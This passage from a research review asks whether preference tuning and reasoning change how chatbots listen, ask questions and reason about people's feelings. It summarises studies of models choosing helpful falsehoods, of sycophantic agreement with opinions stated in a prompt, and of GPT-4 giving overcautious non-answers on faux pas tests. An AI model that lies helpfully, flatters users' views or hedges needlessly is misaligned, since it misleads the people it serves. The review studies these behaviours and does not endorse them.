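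An earlier comparison of base and tuned models used a different trade-off. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, had models play a guide who advises tourists on which mushrooms to pick. Each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's taste. If red is really worth 0 and blue −2, "Red is +1" is false but helpful, because it steers the tourist away from a bad blue mushroom. "Green is +2" may be true but useless if there are no green mushrooms in the patch. Liu and colleagues scored each statement as

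score = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

and estimated λ from the models' choices.

The study included base and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. When free to choose among 30 statements, both tuned models were more truthful and more helpful than their base versions. When the two values conflicted, the base models put helpfulness ahead of honesty, and tuning made them more balanced. Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised λ strongly in four of the seven models tested, for example from 0.50 to 0.85 in the tuned Mixtral, but GPT-4 hardly changed. Many of the extra falsehoods that models chose after reasoning were helpful ones.

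"Helpful" here means that the listener makes a better decision, so these results don't measure kindness. A guide who never mentioned the tourist's feelings could score perfectly. The study shows that tuning can improve two communicative goals at once, which counts against the idea that any gain in one must reduce the other.

### From eight phrases to free text

The politeness task can detect whether a chatbot is less truthful in order to be kind, but none of its eight phrases is a question, an acknowledgement of feeling or advice. It therefore has no counterpart to reply B, which asks the driver what happened. Murthy and colleagues tried to extend their method to open-ended answers but ran into technical problems. For instance, smaller models failed to generate a set of alternatives that covered the whole range from terrible to excellent work.

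Zhao and Hawkins instead compared free-text answers. They collected short replies to the same scenes from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. Another 156 people then chose between human and chatbot replies, and preferred the chatbot's 66% of the time. This preference was strongest (72%) when the speaker's goal was to inform and weakest (about 58%) when no goal was stated. Chatbots also adapted to the goal at least as clearly as people did. When evaluators compared a reply written for the stated goal with one written for another goal, they picked the fitting one 75% of the time when chatbots had written the replies and 66% when people had.

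The chatbots differed from people in the kind of politeness they used. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, such as compliments and expressions of interest, from negative politeness, which uses hedging and indirectness to avoid imposing on the listener. People hedged less as the work got better, but the chatbots kept hedging even when they had good news to give. Zhao and Hawkins worry that a listener could take hedged praise for disappointment, or find it distant.

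These chatbots sound careful, even though a high φ might suggest bluntness, and people mostly like how they sound. The preference is hard to interpret, though, because Zhao and Hawkins found almost no difference in wording or strategy between the preferred replies and the rest. They suspect that some evaluators ignored the rating and the goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer. A single reply about a poem is also very different from a conversation with somebody who is upset.

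### Switching reasoning on and off in the same model

Many recent models let users turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can test its effect without changing the model. Three studies from 2026 did this in open dialogue, and none found that reasoning generally makes a chatbot a worse companion.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested 49 models on what they call emotional accompaniment, which covers conversations about grief, loneliness, relationships and similar troubles. A simulated user talked with each model for three turns, and an LLM judge scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on several dimensions. One was advice restraint, which means not rushing to advise someone who wants to be heard.

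Huang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 11 models, with about 25 matched scenarios for each. With reasoning on, no model scored significantly lower on restraint, and three scored significantly higher. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57. They withdrew the claim that reasoning hurts, which earlier comparisons had seemed to support. In those comparisons, OpenAI's o3 scored 2.21 points lower on restraint than GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 lower than DeepSeek-V3.2, and GLM-Z1-9B scored 2.74 lower than GLM-4-9B. But each pair consisted of two separately trained models, the same problem as in the comparison by Murthy and colleagues.

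The interval is narrow enough to rule out an average loss close to two points. One of the three models that improved was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gained 1.15 points. Murthy and colleagues had used it as one of their reasoning models.

Differences between models can still be large. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, restraint fell by 2.44 points, and GPT-5 offered unsolicited advice about 1.9 times as often. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would have hidden most of the drop. Huang and colleagues then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give no advice unless asked. Its restraint rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's normal level. With two judges from other companies, the recovery was still significant but only about 1.6 points. This is good evidence for the milder claim about training, that a model can keep the ability to listen without using it by default.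 Huang and colleagues suspect that training over-optimised helpfulness, but they did not test the cause.

LLM judges assigned all of these scores. When Huang and colleagues applied their scoring to real conversations between people, it correlated only weakly (0.17) with how empathic the people seeking support had found their supporters. Most of those ratings were near the top of the scale, which limits the comparison. Still, what the judges score as restraint may differ from what a person in distress would notice.

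Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, separated understanding the user from answering well. In their test, EYT-Bench, a model talks with a simulated user for up to ten turns. At each turn it must label the user's emotion and intentions, including a latent intention that the user hasn't stated. A separate prompt asks it to reply, and an LLM judge scores the reply for empathy. Gong and colleagues ran two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 with reasoning off and on, using two collections of user profiles:

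| Model and user profiles | Latent intention, off → on | Empathy (0–100), off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, structured profiles | 34% → 42% | 72.3 → 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, structured profiles | 28% → 49% | 73.5 → 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B, free-text profiles | 30% → 77% | 69.5 → 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, free-text profiles | 28% → 78% | 66.7 → 70.5 |

With the free-text profiles, reasoning more than doubled accuracy on latent intentions and raised accuracy on emotions from about 14% to over 70%, but empathy scores barely changed. So a model can get much better at working out what somebody wants without giving replies that a judge finds more empathic. This fits the distinction between social reasoning and its expression. However, accuracy was measured against labels from the language model that played the user.

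The empathy scores might also have stayed flat because the judge model was insensitive to differences in empathy. When Gong and colleagues had another model judge a small sample, the average empathy score fell by 61 points for one chatbot and rose by 31 for another. A change of two or four points means very little when changing the judge can move scores this much.

A third test, reported in *JaleesBench* (2026), scored Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spiritual companionship in 140 scenarios, each repeated under six kinds of pressure. Turning reasoning on changed the score from −0.34 to −0.30 for Gemma, from −0.18 to −0.17 for GLM and from +0.23 to +0.20 for Claude. The differences between the models were much larger than any of these changes. Reasoning did help Gemma with a classic reasoning puzzle, which it failed with reasoning off and solved with reasoning on. The paper's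 explanation is that the models failed to recognise what kind of situation they were in, and more reasoning about the wrong situation did not change their advice.

Models may still reason when reasoning is switched off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes models that leave the reasoning section empty but reason in the visible answer. Qwen3-8B, for example, wrote "wait" in the middle of its solution to a competition mathematics problem. If models do the same in emotional conversations, on/off tests compare more reasoning with less, and could underestimate its effect. The jump in Gemma's accuracy shows that the switch can still make a large difference.

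### Questions inside the reasoning

The text that reasoning models produce before they answer, called a reasoning trace, is full of conversational moves. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected traces for 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and similar subjects. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a tuned model built on the same base model, and QwQ-32B with a tuned Qwen model. They used an LLM judge to mark questions and answers, changes of perspective, and reconciliations of conflicting views in the traces.

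After allowing for length, R1's traces were 35 percentage points more likely than V3's step-by-step answers to contain a question that is then resolved, 21 points more likely to contain a shift in perspective, and 19 points more likely to contain views that are then reconciled. They also contained more disagreement and agreement. The ordinary tuned models mostly gave information, opinions and suggestions in a monologue.

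When R1's reasoning trace contains a question, it also contains the answer, usually a line or two later, and the user has no chance to respond, whereas a clarifying question to the driver is useful because only the driver knows the answer. The questions in the trace therefore don't show that reasoning restores the give and take that instruction tuning removed. The tuned models' monologues aren't evidence of poor listening either, because mathematics problems involve no feelings to acknowledge and usually need no clarification.

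Kim and colleagues' training experiments suggest that these conversational moves serve a different purpose, which is to help the model find errors and try other approaches. The researchers rewarded small models only for correct answers in the required format, and the models began to question themselves and shift perspective without being rewarded for it. Nothing in the reward encouraged them to ask the user a question or wait for the answer. In a version of R1, the researchers also amplified a feature that is active when people express surprise in conversation, as with "Oh!". Accuracy on an arithmetic game rose from 27% to 55%, and the reasoning traces contained more questions and changes of perspective.

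## What preference data reward, and how conversation changes during training

Averaging over people with different needs could explain why a chatbot treats every disappointed driver alike, but not why it would favour tips over sympathy. For that to happen, raters would have to prefer tips, or reward models would have to amplify a weaker preference for them. Both depend on the comparisons that developers collect, and therefore on what they ask raters to judge.

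### What developers ask raters to judge

OpenAI changed its instructions to InstructGPT's labellers during the project. Labellers were to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the final version of the instructions, a helpful reply followed the user's intention and helped to solve their task. Labellers were to favour clear language and answers to the question the user meant to ask, and to mark down rambling. Asking for clarification counted as helpful if an instruction was too confusing. The instructions covered feelings mainly under harmlessness, which included treating people with kindness, respect and consideration. In borderline cases, labellers had to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant.

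Most prompts gave little reason to think about feelings. OpenAI sorted about 48,000 of them by use and found that 45% asked the model to write something, such as an advert or a short story, while only 8% were chats.

Anthropic's instructions came much closer to describing attunement. Crowdworkers talked with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. In longer guidance, Bai and colleagues told them that a reply could help directly or draw out information that would make helping easier later. When somebody describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", but somebody with a practical request probably wants a concise answer without irrelevant questions. In the guidance's example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to a cat. Replying "Can you describe them in more detail?" is friendly, but the assistant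 could start helping without the description. By this standard, reply B suits the driver who has only described a feeling, and reply A suits the one who asks what to practise.

It is less clear how often the guidance made a difference. Bai and colleagues later sent their regular workers six ideas for testing helpfulness, including rewriting text, asking questions about a long document and requesting very short or very long answers. None of the six involved a personal problem. Workers could also record how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a desperate need counted no more than a moderate preference, as in the earlier example of the drivers.

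GPT-4 graded the replies in UltraFeedback for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. People graded the replies in Nvidia's first two HelpSteer datasets for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A grader could treat kindness as part of helpfulness, but neither list has a separate criterion for how the user feels.

### What raters choose and what reward models learn

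Raters may not follow instructions closely, so their choices are better evidence than the instructions themselves. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,394 people from 74 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the replies on a 100-point slider. A classifier estimated the probability that each reply showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion or curiosity. "Curiosity" here means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand a person better, which is close to what reply B does.

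A combined measure of reasoning and nuance mattered most. The coefficients imply that a reply 10 percentage points higher on this measure had about 11% better odds of getting the top score in its turn, and a score about 13% higher. Kyrychenko and colleagues give 18% and 24% because they divided the effect of going from 0 to 1 by ten, which overstates a small step on an exponential scale. The same rise in compassion went with a score only about 2% higher. For curiosity, it went with about 3% better odds of getting the top score but a score about 2% lower. Personal stories lowered both the odds of getting the top score and the score itself.

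These raters rewarded good reasoning far more than compassion, but didn't penalize compassion. When they could choose any topic, curiosity improved a reply's odds of being rated highest by about 5%. The other conversations, about 60% of the total, were about the raters' values or subjects they considered controversial, where a well-reasoned answer may be the better one. We can learn little from those conversations about what the same people would want after bad news.

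A reward model can also exaggerate what raters like. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and on a similar dataset, Community. They made 25 versions from different subsets of the data, so that each pair of replies was in the training data for 20 versions but not for the other five. They compared how well the two groups predicted the human choice. If the versions trained on a pair gave the preferred reply a 90% chance of winning and the others gave it 40%, the models would have memorised that choice without learning a general rule that predicts it.

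The models learned a general rule that longer and more complex replies are better. They applied it even to new pairs where people had chosen the shorter reply, and mostly got such pairs right only if they had memorised them. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the preferred reply was a single word. The models also generalised easily to replies that do what the user asks, but had to memorise cases where people preferred a refusal. Measures of sycophancy contributed little to the predictions. These are associations rather than proven causes, though a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

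Length bias discourages a chatbot from ending its reply early, but it need not make the chatbot colder, because a long reply has room for sympathy. Reply B is short because the driver has to speak next. A reward model that favours length would probably give a higher score to a version that asks what happened and then gives the five tips anyway. Length bias is therefore one plausible cause of formulaic warmth, in which a reply opens with sympathy and then gives advice. Verhoeven and colleagues also point to earlier experiments in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features, often with little loss in the tuned model's performance.

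### Questions and acknowledgements during training

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) come closest to a causal test in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They counted three kinds of grounding act, the moves people use to build a shared understanding. A clarification prevents a misunderstanding ("Do you mean the theory test?"), a follow-up asks for more about what somebody has said ("What happened?"), and an acknowledgement signals understanding ("I see").

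They took 100 conversations from each of three collections. In one, crowdworkers with some training gave emotional support; in the others, teachers taught English and people tried to persuade others to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, the researchers gave ChatGPT the real conversation so far, told it to play that role, and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled the main grounding act, if there was one, in the model's message and in the human original. These are the shares of messages with each act:

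| Setting | Act | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 10.8% | 27.9% |
| | Acknowledgement | 1.1% | 12.9% |
| | Clarification | 0% | 3.1% |
| Teaching | Follow-up | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| | Acknowledgement | 5.7% | 16.6% |
| | Clarification | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Persuasion | Follow-up | 1.7% | 8.2% |
| | Acknowledgement | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| | Clarification | 0% | 0.3% |

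Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain grounding acts, though averaging the nine drops in the table gives about 73%. The drops varied widely, and ChatGPT asked follow-ups about as often as the teachers did.

The figures for acknowledgement also need careful interpretation, because a message counted only if it did nothing else. When someone was sad that their friends were upset about their new job, ChatGPT began, "I can understand why that would make you feel down," and then reassured them. The reassurance kept this message from being counted, even though it acknowledged the person's feeling. The measure is useful for showing whether a model acknowledges and then lets the other person continue, but a low score doesn't mean that the model ignored the feeling.

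A model could also ask as often as people do, but at the wrong moments. To measure timing, the researchers used Cohen's kappa (κ), which compares how often two speakers agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose that, in 100 turns, a supporter asks a follow-up in 28 and the model in 11, and that both ask in 5. Neither asks in 66, so they agree on 71% of turns. By chance, they would agree on 0.28 × 0.11 + 0.72 × 0.89 = 67%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is then about 0.12. These numbers roughly reproduce ChatGPT's actual result for follow-ups in emotional support.

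People don't always agree on when to ask, either. When Shaikh and colleagues had pairs of therapists and counsellors continue the same conversations, their agreement (kappa) was 0.36 for follow-ups and about 0.3 for acknowledgements. It was 0.48 for clarifications, but there were only four clarifications.

To find the source of the gap, the researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model. They ran SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, saving ten checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages) during each. At each checkpoint, they had the model write the supporters' messages again. Agreement with people, measured by kappa, showed no trend during SFT. During DPO it fell for all three acts, and its correlation with training steps was −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

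They also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had tuned on human preferences, including Anthropic's. This suite has the advantage of including the base model. The table gives the frequency of each act in emotional support, with kappa in brackets:

| Model | Follow-ups | Acknowledgements | Clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% (0.36) | 12.9% (0.30) | 3.1% (0.48) |
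| Mistral, SFT | 20.0% (0.18) | 12.1% (0.27) | 0.5% (0.12) |
| Mistral, SFT and DPO | 16.0% (0.15) | 19.1% (0.19) | 0.9% (0.10) |
| Llama, base | 15.6% (0.18) | 15.3% (0.23) | 3.0% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT | 15.2% (0.19) | 16.7% (0.29) | 2.2% (0.14) |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 11.2% (0.12) | 16.1% (0.18) | 2.1% (0.05) |
| Llama, SFT and PPO | 12.1% (0.13) | 14.1% (0.20) | 2.6% (0.07) |

Preference optimisation with either DPO or PPO lowered agreement in every comparison. For Llama, Shaikh and colleagues found that kappa fell by an average of 42.5% after DPO and 39.0% after PPO, while the acts became only 12.1% and 7.0% less frequent.

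Mistral acknowledged more often after DPO than before, and more often than people, which shows most clearly that the models did not simply lose a behaviour. Rough estimates, made by running the kappa formula backwards from rounded figures, suggest that most of the extra acknowledgements came where people did something else. In 100 turns, people acknowledged about 13 times. Mistral matched about 4.5 of those before DPO and 5 afterwards, while its acknowledgements at other moments rose from about 7.5 to 14.

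Follow-ups changed differently. By the same arithmetic, about 45% of Mistral's follow-ups coincided with a person's both before and after DPO. Kappa fell here because the model asked fewer questions, not because it placed them worse. This is more consistent with a weaker general tendency to ask than with a poorer ability to judge when to ask.

The base Llama model already asked follow-up questions only a little over half as often as people did. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) hardly changed this, and preference optimisation widened the gap.

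These results are tentative. The correlations come from a single training run of one small model, and neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so ten checkpoints provide less evidence than ten separate runs would. The confidence intervals for Mistral before and after DPO overlap for all three acts. DPO also started from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with people, and part of that checkpoint's lead may have been luck. That could explain some of the drop from SFT to DPO, but it less easily explains the steady decline during DPO. An acknowledgement where the human supporter asked a question also isn't necessarily a mistake.

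### Why tuned models might ask less

The preference data in UltraFeedback are a possible cause. Shaikh and colleagues found questions of any kind in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones. If the two replies in a pair were independent, a reply with a question would be preferred to one without about 42% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a score about 0.34 lower, a modest penalty that training can apply repeatedly.

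The search could not distinguish useful clarifying questions from rhetorical ones or from those that avoided the task. Graders may have disliked the weak answers in which questions tended to appear, rather than the questions themselves. The researchers' own explanation is that people judging a single reply can agree on whether it is accurate, relevant and clear, but a question helps only later in the conversation. This matches the earlier argument about judging one turn at a time, and it is why some developers now also train on later turns.

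The Archangel results make it unlikely that UltraFeedback is the full explanation. Those models learned partly from Anthropic's comparisons, whose raters were explicitly allowed to reward useful questions and empathy, but the models' follow-ups still became rarer. The other datasets in the mixture may have outweighed Anthropic's, or the raters may have preferred direct answers despite the guidance.

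### Asking the model to ask

If preference optimisation only changes a model's defaults, instructing the model to ask questions should make it ask them again. Shaikh and colleagues told ChatGPT to clarify when necessary, ask follow-ups and acknowledge what people said, carefully and without overdoing it, like a trained therapist. In emotional support, follow-ups rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Acknowledgements rose only from 1.1% to 2.5%, and clarifications from none to 1.2%.

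The researchers concluded that prompting alone could not easily fix the problem, because the model overused questions and its agreement with people barely improved. Kappa was slightly below zero for clarifications, but for follow-ups it more than doubled, from 0.12 to 0.26. The reported figures imply that the supporter asked a follow-up at about 28 of every 100 turns. ChatGPT originally asked at about 5 of those 28 turns and 6 others. With the prompt, it asked at about 18 of the 28 and 24 others. The share of its questions that coincided with the supporter's hardly changed, at a little under half. For two counsellors who agree as closely as those in the study, that share would be roughly 55%.

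The prompt restored and exaggerated the model's habit of asking follow-up questions, but did little to improve its judgement of when to ask them. This supports the view that training suppressed the behaviour. It also shows why restoring the behaviour isn't the same as restoring attunement, since a user who asks for advice can reasonably object to getting more questions.

Asking more questions can have other drawbacks. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that grounding establishes only enough understanding for the purpose at hand and does not ensure that the answer is right. It suggests that people who have answered a chatbot's clarifying questions may feel better understood and then check its answer less carefully.

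### Newer chatbots in use

Evidence on later models comes mostly from finished chatbots, not from training checkpoints. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real conversations with OpenAI's models, taken from WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, a collection in which a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the turns.

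Chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, the same rate as the human assistants in MultiWOZ. The claim that language models clarify three times less often than people compares chatbots with their users, who have a different job in the conversation. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and asked almost 16 times as many follow-ups as the chatbots. When assistants didn't ask, users corrected chatbots much more often than human assistants (18% of turns compared with 3%). The tasks differed, though, so the chatbots may have faced vaguer requests.

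The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. They also acknowledged what users said too often, which Shaikh and colleagues say gives a false sense of understanding. Both findings fit the pattern described earlier, in which tuned models still sound sympathetic or attentive but rarely stop and wait for the user.

The researchers then built RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. A model passes if it asks a follow-up or clarifying question when, and only when, the message calls for one. In one message that calls for clarification, the user says a friend won't help them and asks what to do. The models tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model o3-mini, averaged about 23%. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was.

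That 2% probably overstates the failure. The researchers picked the messages with a model that predicts what users will do next. The model was only moderately better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is chance), though they kept only the cases it had predicted correctly. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as needing clarification, yet many people would be happy with a list of common causes. As with ChatGPT, a prompt made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose to 54% when it was told which type of question to ask, based on the output of a predictor of the same kind trained on a separate part of the data.

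RIFTS cannot show the effect of tuning, because every model in the test was already tuned. Shaikh and colleagues mention evidence that models tend to follow instructions before anyone trains them to, probably because the web has so many instructional articles. The newest model they tested, o3-mini, is nearly two years old, and chatbots have changed a lot since.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) shows how far instructions can shift the balance. In this trial, a chatbot was prompted to help people reflect. Its most common type of turn, 30% of the total, restated what the person had said, validated it and asked an open question. Another 27% did the same without the validation. The chatbot praised one participant in 24% of its turns and another in 73%, and it challenged people in only about 1%. The trial didn't compare models before and after tuning. But the chatbot asked an open question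 in more than half its turns, so it clearly hadn't lost the ability to ask, though it's harder to establish whether it asked the right questions.

### Helpfulness training compared with coding training, and with none

The results so far concern preference data in general. A 2026 experiment tested whether helpfulness data do more damage than other data, though to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers began with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents. They then trained copies of it on either helpful answers or programming problems, and tested how much compassion for animals each one showed:

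| Further training | Helpfulness data | Coding data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.7% | 65.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 18.7% | 32.0% |

The two comparisons used different helpfulness datasets, and the model trained on helpfulness scored much lower in both. The gap in compassion also held across languages, but a gap in general moral reasoning did not. On the English test of moral reasoning, the model scored 46.4% after SFT on helpfulness data and 71.9% after SFT on coding data. On the multilingual version, the scores were 52.3% and 51.2%.

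Coding training raised the compassion score above the base model's, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much compassion the helpfulness data removed. The SFT datasets also differed in size, with about 15,000 helpful answers and 110,000 coding examples. The gap may arise because general-purpose answers overlap more with questions about values and so overwrite more of what the model had learned about them, while code leaves it intact.

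This is at most suggestive about conversation. A model can show concern for farm animals in an answer about ethics and still give a disappointed driver five tips, or the reverse. The compassion was also a recent addition from synthetic documents, whereas a model learns ways of listening from a vast amount of ordinary text, so these may be harder to remove. The method still applies to conversation, because showing that helpfulness training caused a change requires comparing it with an equal amount of some other training.

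*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) collected 1,015 interactions in which people used four models for five tasks, including social conversation. Two of the models were OpenAI's Davinci, which was not instruction-tuned, and its instruction-tuned counterpart, TextDavinci. In conversation, people rated TextDavinci as more human but less specific than Davinci.

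The tuned model was rated more human but less specific, the opposite of what we would expect if instruction tuning mainly favoured dense, informative replies at the expense of social ones. In research on dialogue, however, "specific" usually means fitted to what the other person has just said, not full of facts. If tuning taught the model a pleasant general manner, we would expect it to sound more human while its replies fit the conversation less closely. Both models predate ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots, but it suggests that greater warmth could already come with poorer fit in 2022.

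## Tests of social reasoning before and after tuning

A tuned model that asks fewer questions may understand people less well, or it may understand them and still reply badly. Three kinds of test help to tell these apart. They check whether a model answers questions about people's minds correctly, predicts what people will do, and acts well towards them. With the driver who failed again, the model would need to recognise the shame in the message, predict how the driver would react to five tips, and write a reply that helps. A model can do well at one and badly at another, and tuning seems to affect them differently.

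### Questions about what people believe

The standard test of reasoning about minds, often called theory of mind, is the false-belief task. For example, Dave puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and somebody then moves the book to a basket. The task is to say where Dave will look for the book.

In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) gave 192 short stories of this kind to OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published copies from each stage of training. They compared the probabilities that each copy gave to the two locations as the next word. Some stories ended with "Dave thinks the book is in the", and others with "Dave looks for the book in the", which doesn't mention a belief. After the first stage of pretraining, the version with 13 billion parameters scored below chance on false-belief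 stories with the second ending. SFT and DPO improved that score markedly, while scores with the first ending stayed much the same.

This score rose, but it should have fallen if tuning removed social reasoning. Part of the gain may be a change of bias, because a model that favoured the original location in every story would do better on stories about false beliefs and worse on those where Dave had watched the move. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who studied the same models separately, found small gains on false beliefs and mixed effects on true ones. The reasoning is also fragile, since the word "thinks" pushed the models towards the original location even in stories where Dave had seen the move.

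In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 base and tuned models on the same stories. Scores rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size, but instruction tuning made no significant difference. The base version of OLMo 2 13B and its tuned variants shared the top model score of 74.5%, compared with about 83% for people. A regression across five model families could have missed a small effect of tuning, but it should have detected a large general drop in scores.

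### A failure that looked like caution

An older study shows how easily researchers can mistake a model's manner of answering for a lack of understanding. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 comparison of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection, but scored well below them on faux pas.

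In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. GPT-4 identified that Jill would be hurt. But when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't make this clear, whereas the expected answer is no.

The researchers considered three explanations. GPT-4 might fail to infer what Lisa knew, it might produce the right explanation without ranking it above the others, or it might rank it first but not commit to it. So they asked GPT-4 instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not known. It answered correctly every time, which favours the third explanation.

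A model that always assumed ignorance would also pass that version. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote three variants of new stories, in which the remark implied that the speaker didn't know, implied that they did, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers changed with the evidence, and it said it was unsure in 42 of its 90 answers to the stories with no clue. Llama 2 70B had scored higher than people on the original test, but its answers barely differed between the stories that implied knowledge and those that gave no clue. It also reported an offensive remark in every story, including those without one.

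Strachan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to stop GPT-4 from making things up had made it overcautious. They had no base version of GPT-4 to check this against. Llama 2 Chat was also tuned, but its answers never expressed uncertainty, so tuning doesn't always produce this kind of caution.

Later models do better on the classic tests. *OmniToM* (2026) gives GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores of 84 and 88 for identifying the type of belief in faux pas stories, close to their 87 and 91 for false-belief stories. Models still do worse than people on harder questions. For *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) had experts write 800 questions that resist shortcuts, partly as training material for social reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got 87–88% on an easier public test but less than 61% on these questions, where people scored almost 90%.

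### Having social reasoning and using it

If asked, a chatbot might answer that a driver is ashamed, yet still reply to the driver with five tips. *SimpleToM*, by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), tests for this kind of gap between inferring a person's mental state and applying that inference. It uses 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

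| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4o could say that Mary didn't know about the mould, but in most stories it judged the character as if they had known. The awareness scores in the first column may overstate some models' ability, since the character is unaware in every story and a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B got 91.8% on the awareness question, while a larger model in the same family got 62.1%.

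Gu and colleagues then put the model's own answer about what the character knew into the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting the character's behaviour rose from 49.5% to 82.8%, and Claude's from 67.0% to 96.9%. Claude's accuracy at judging whether the behaviour was reasonable rose from 24.9% to 84.1%, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2%. A general instruction to consider everybody's mental state barely changed accuracy. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, but the reasoning sometimes left out the character's point of view. In a story about a venomous snake hidden in a toolbox, GPT-4o reasoned about how a neighbour would avoid the danger, although the neighbour couldn't have known about the snake.

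Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found similar recovery in smaller models. A reminder raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, and brief further training on a related question with its answer took it to 69.7%. Showing the model such a question in the prompt instead raised behaviour to 66.0% but lowered judgement from 26.2% to 14.0%. Much of the gap therefore comes from the model not using what it can already infer, though some of it may be a real limit. Exact scores also depend heavily on the procedure. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% on judgement for Llama 3.1 8B, about twice the 26.2% found here.

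Neither study included base models, so they can't show whether tuning widened the gap. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) offers a parallel. It compared attention heads, the components that move information from one part of a text to another, in the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tuning left the heads that retrieve the correct answer almost unchanged and strengthened those that carry an opinion stated in the prompt. The overall trend was an increase of about a third in the effect of these opinion heads. The effect of the ten strongest more than doubled, but picking the strongest exaggerates the change. The model kept the knowledge, but the stated opinion gained more influence over the answer. Nobody has traced whether the same happens with a user's feelings.

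### Predicting what people do

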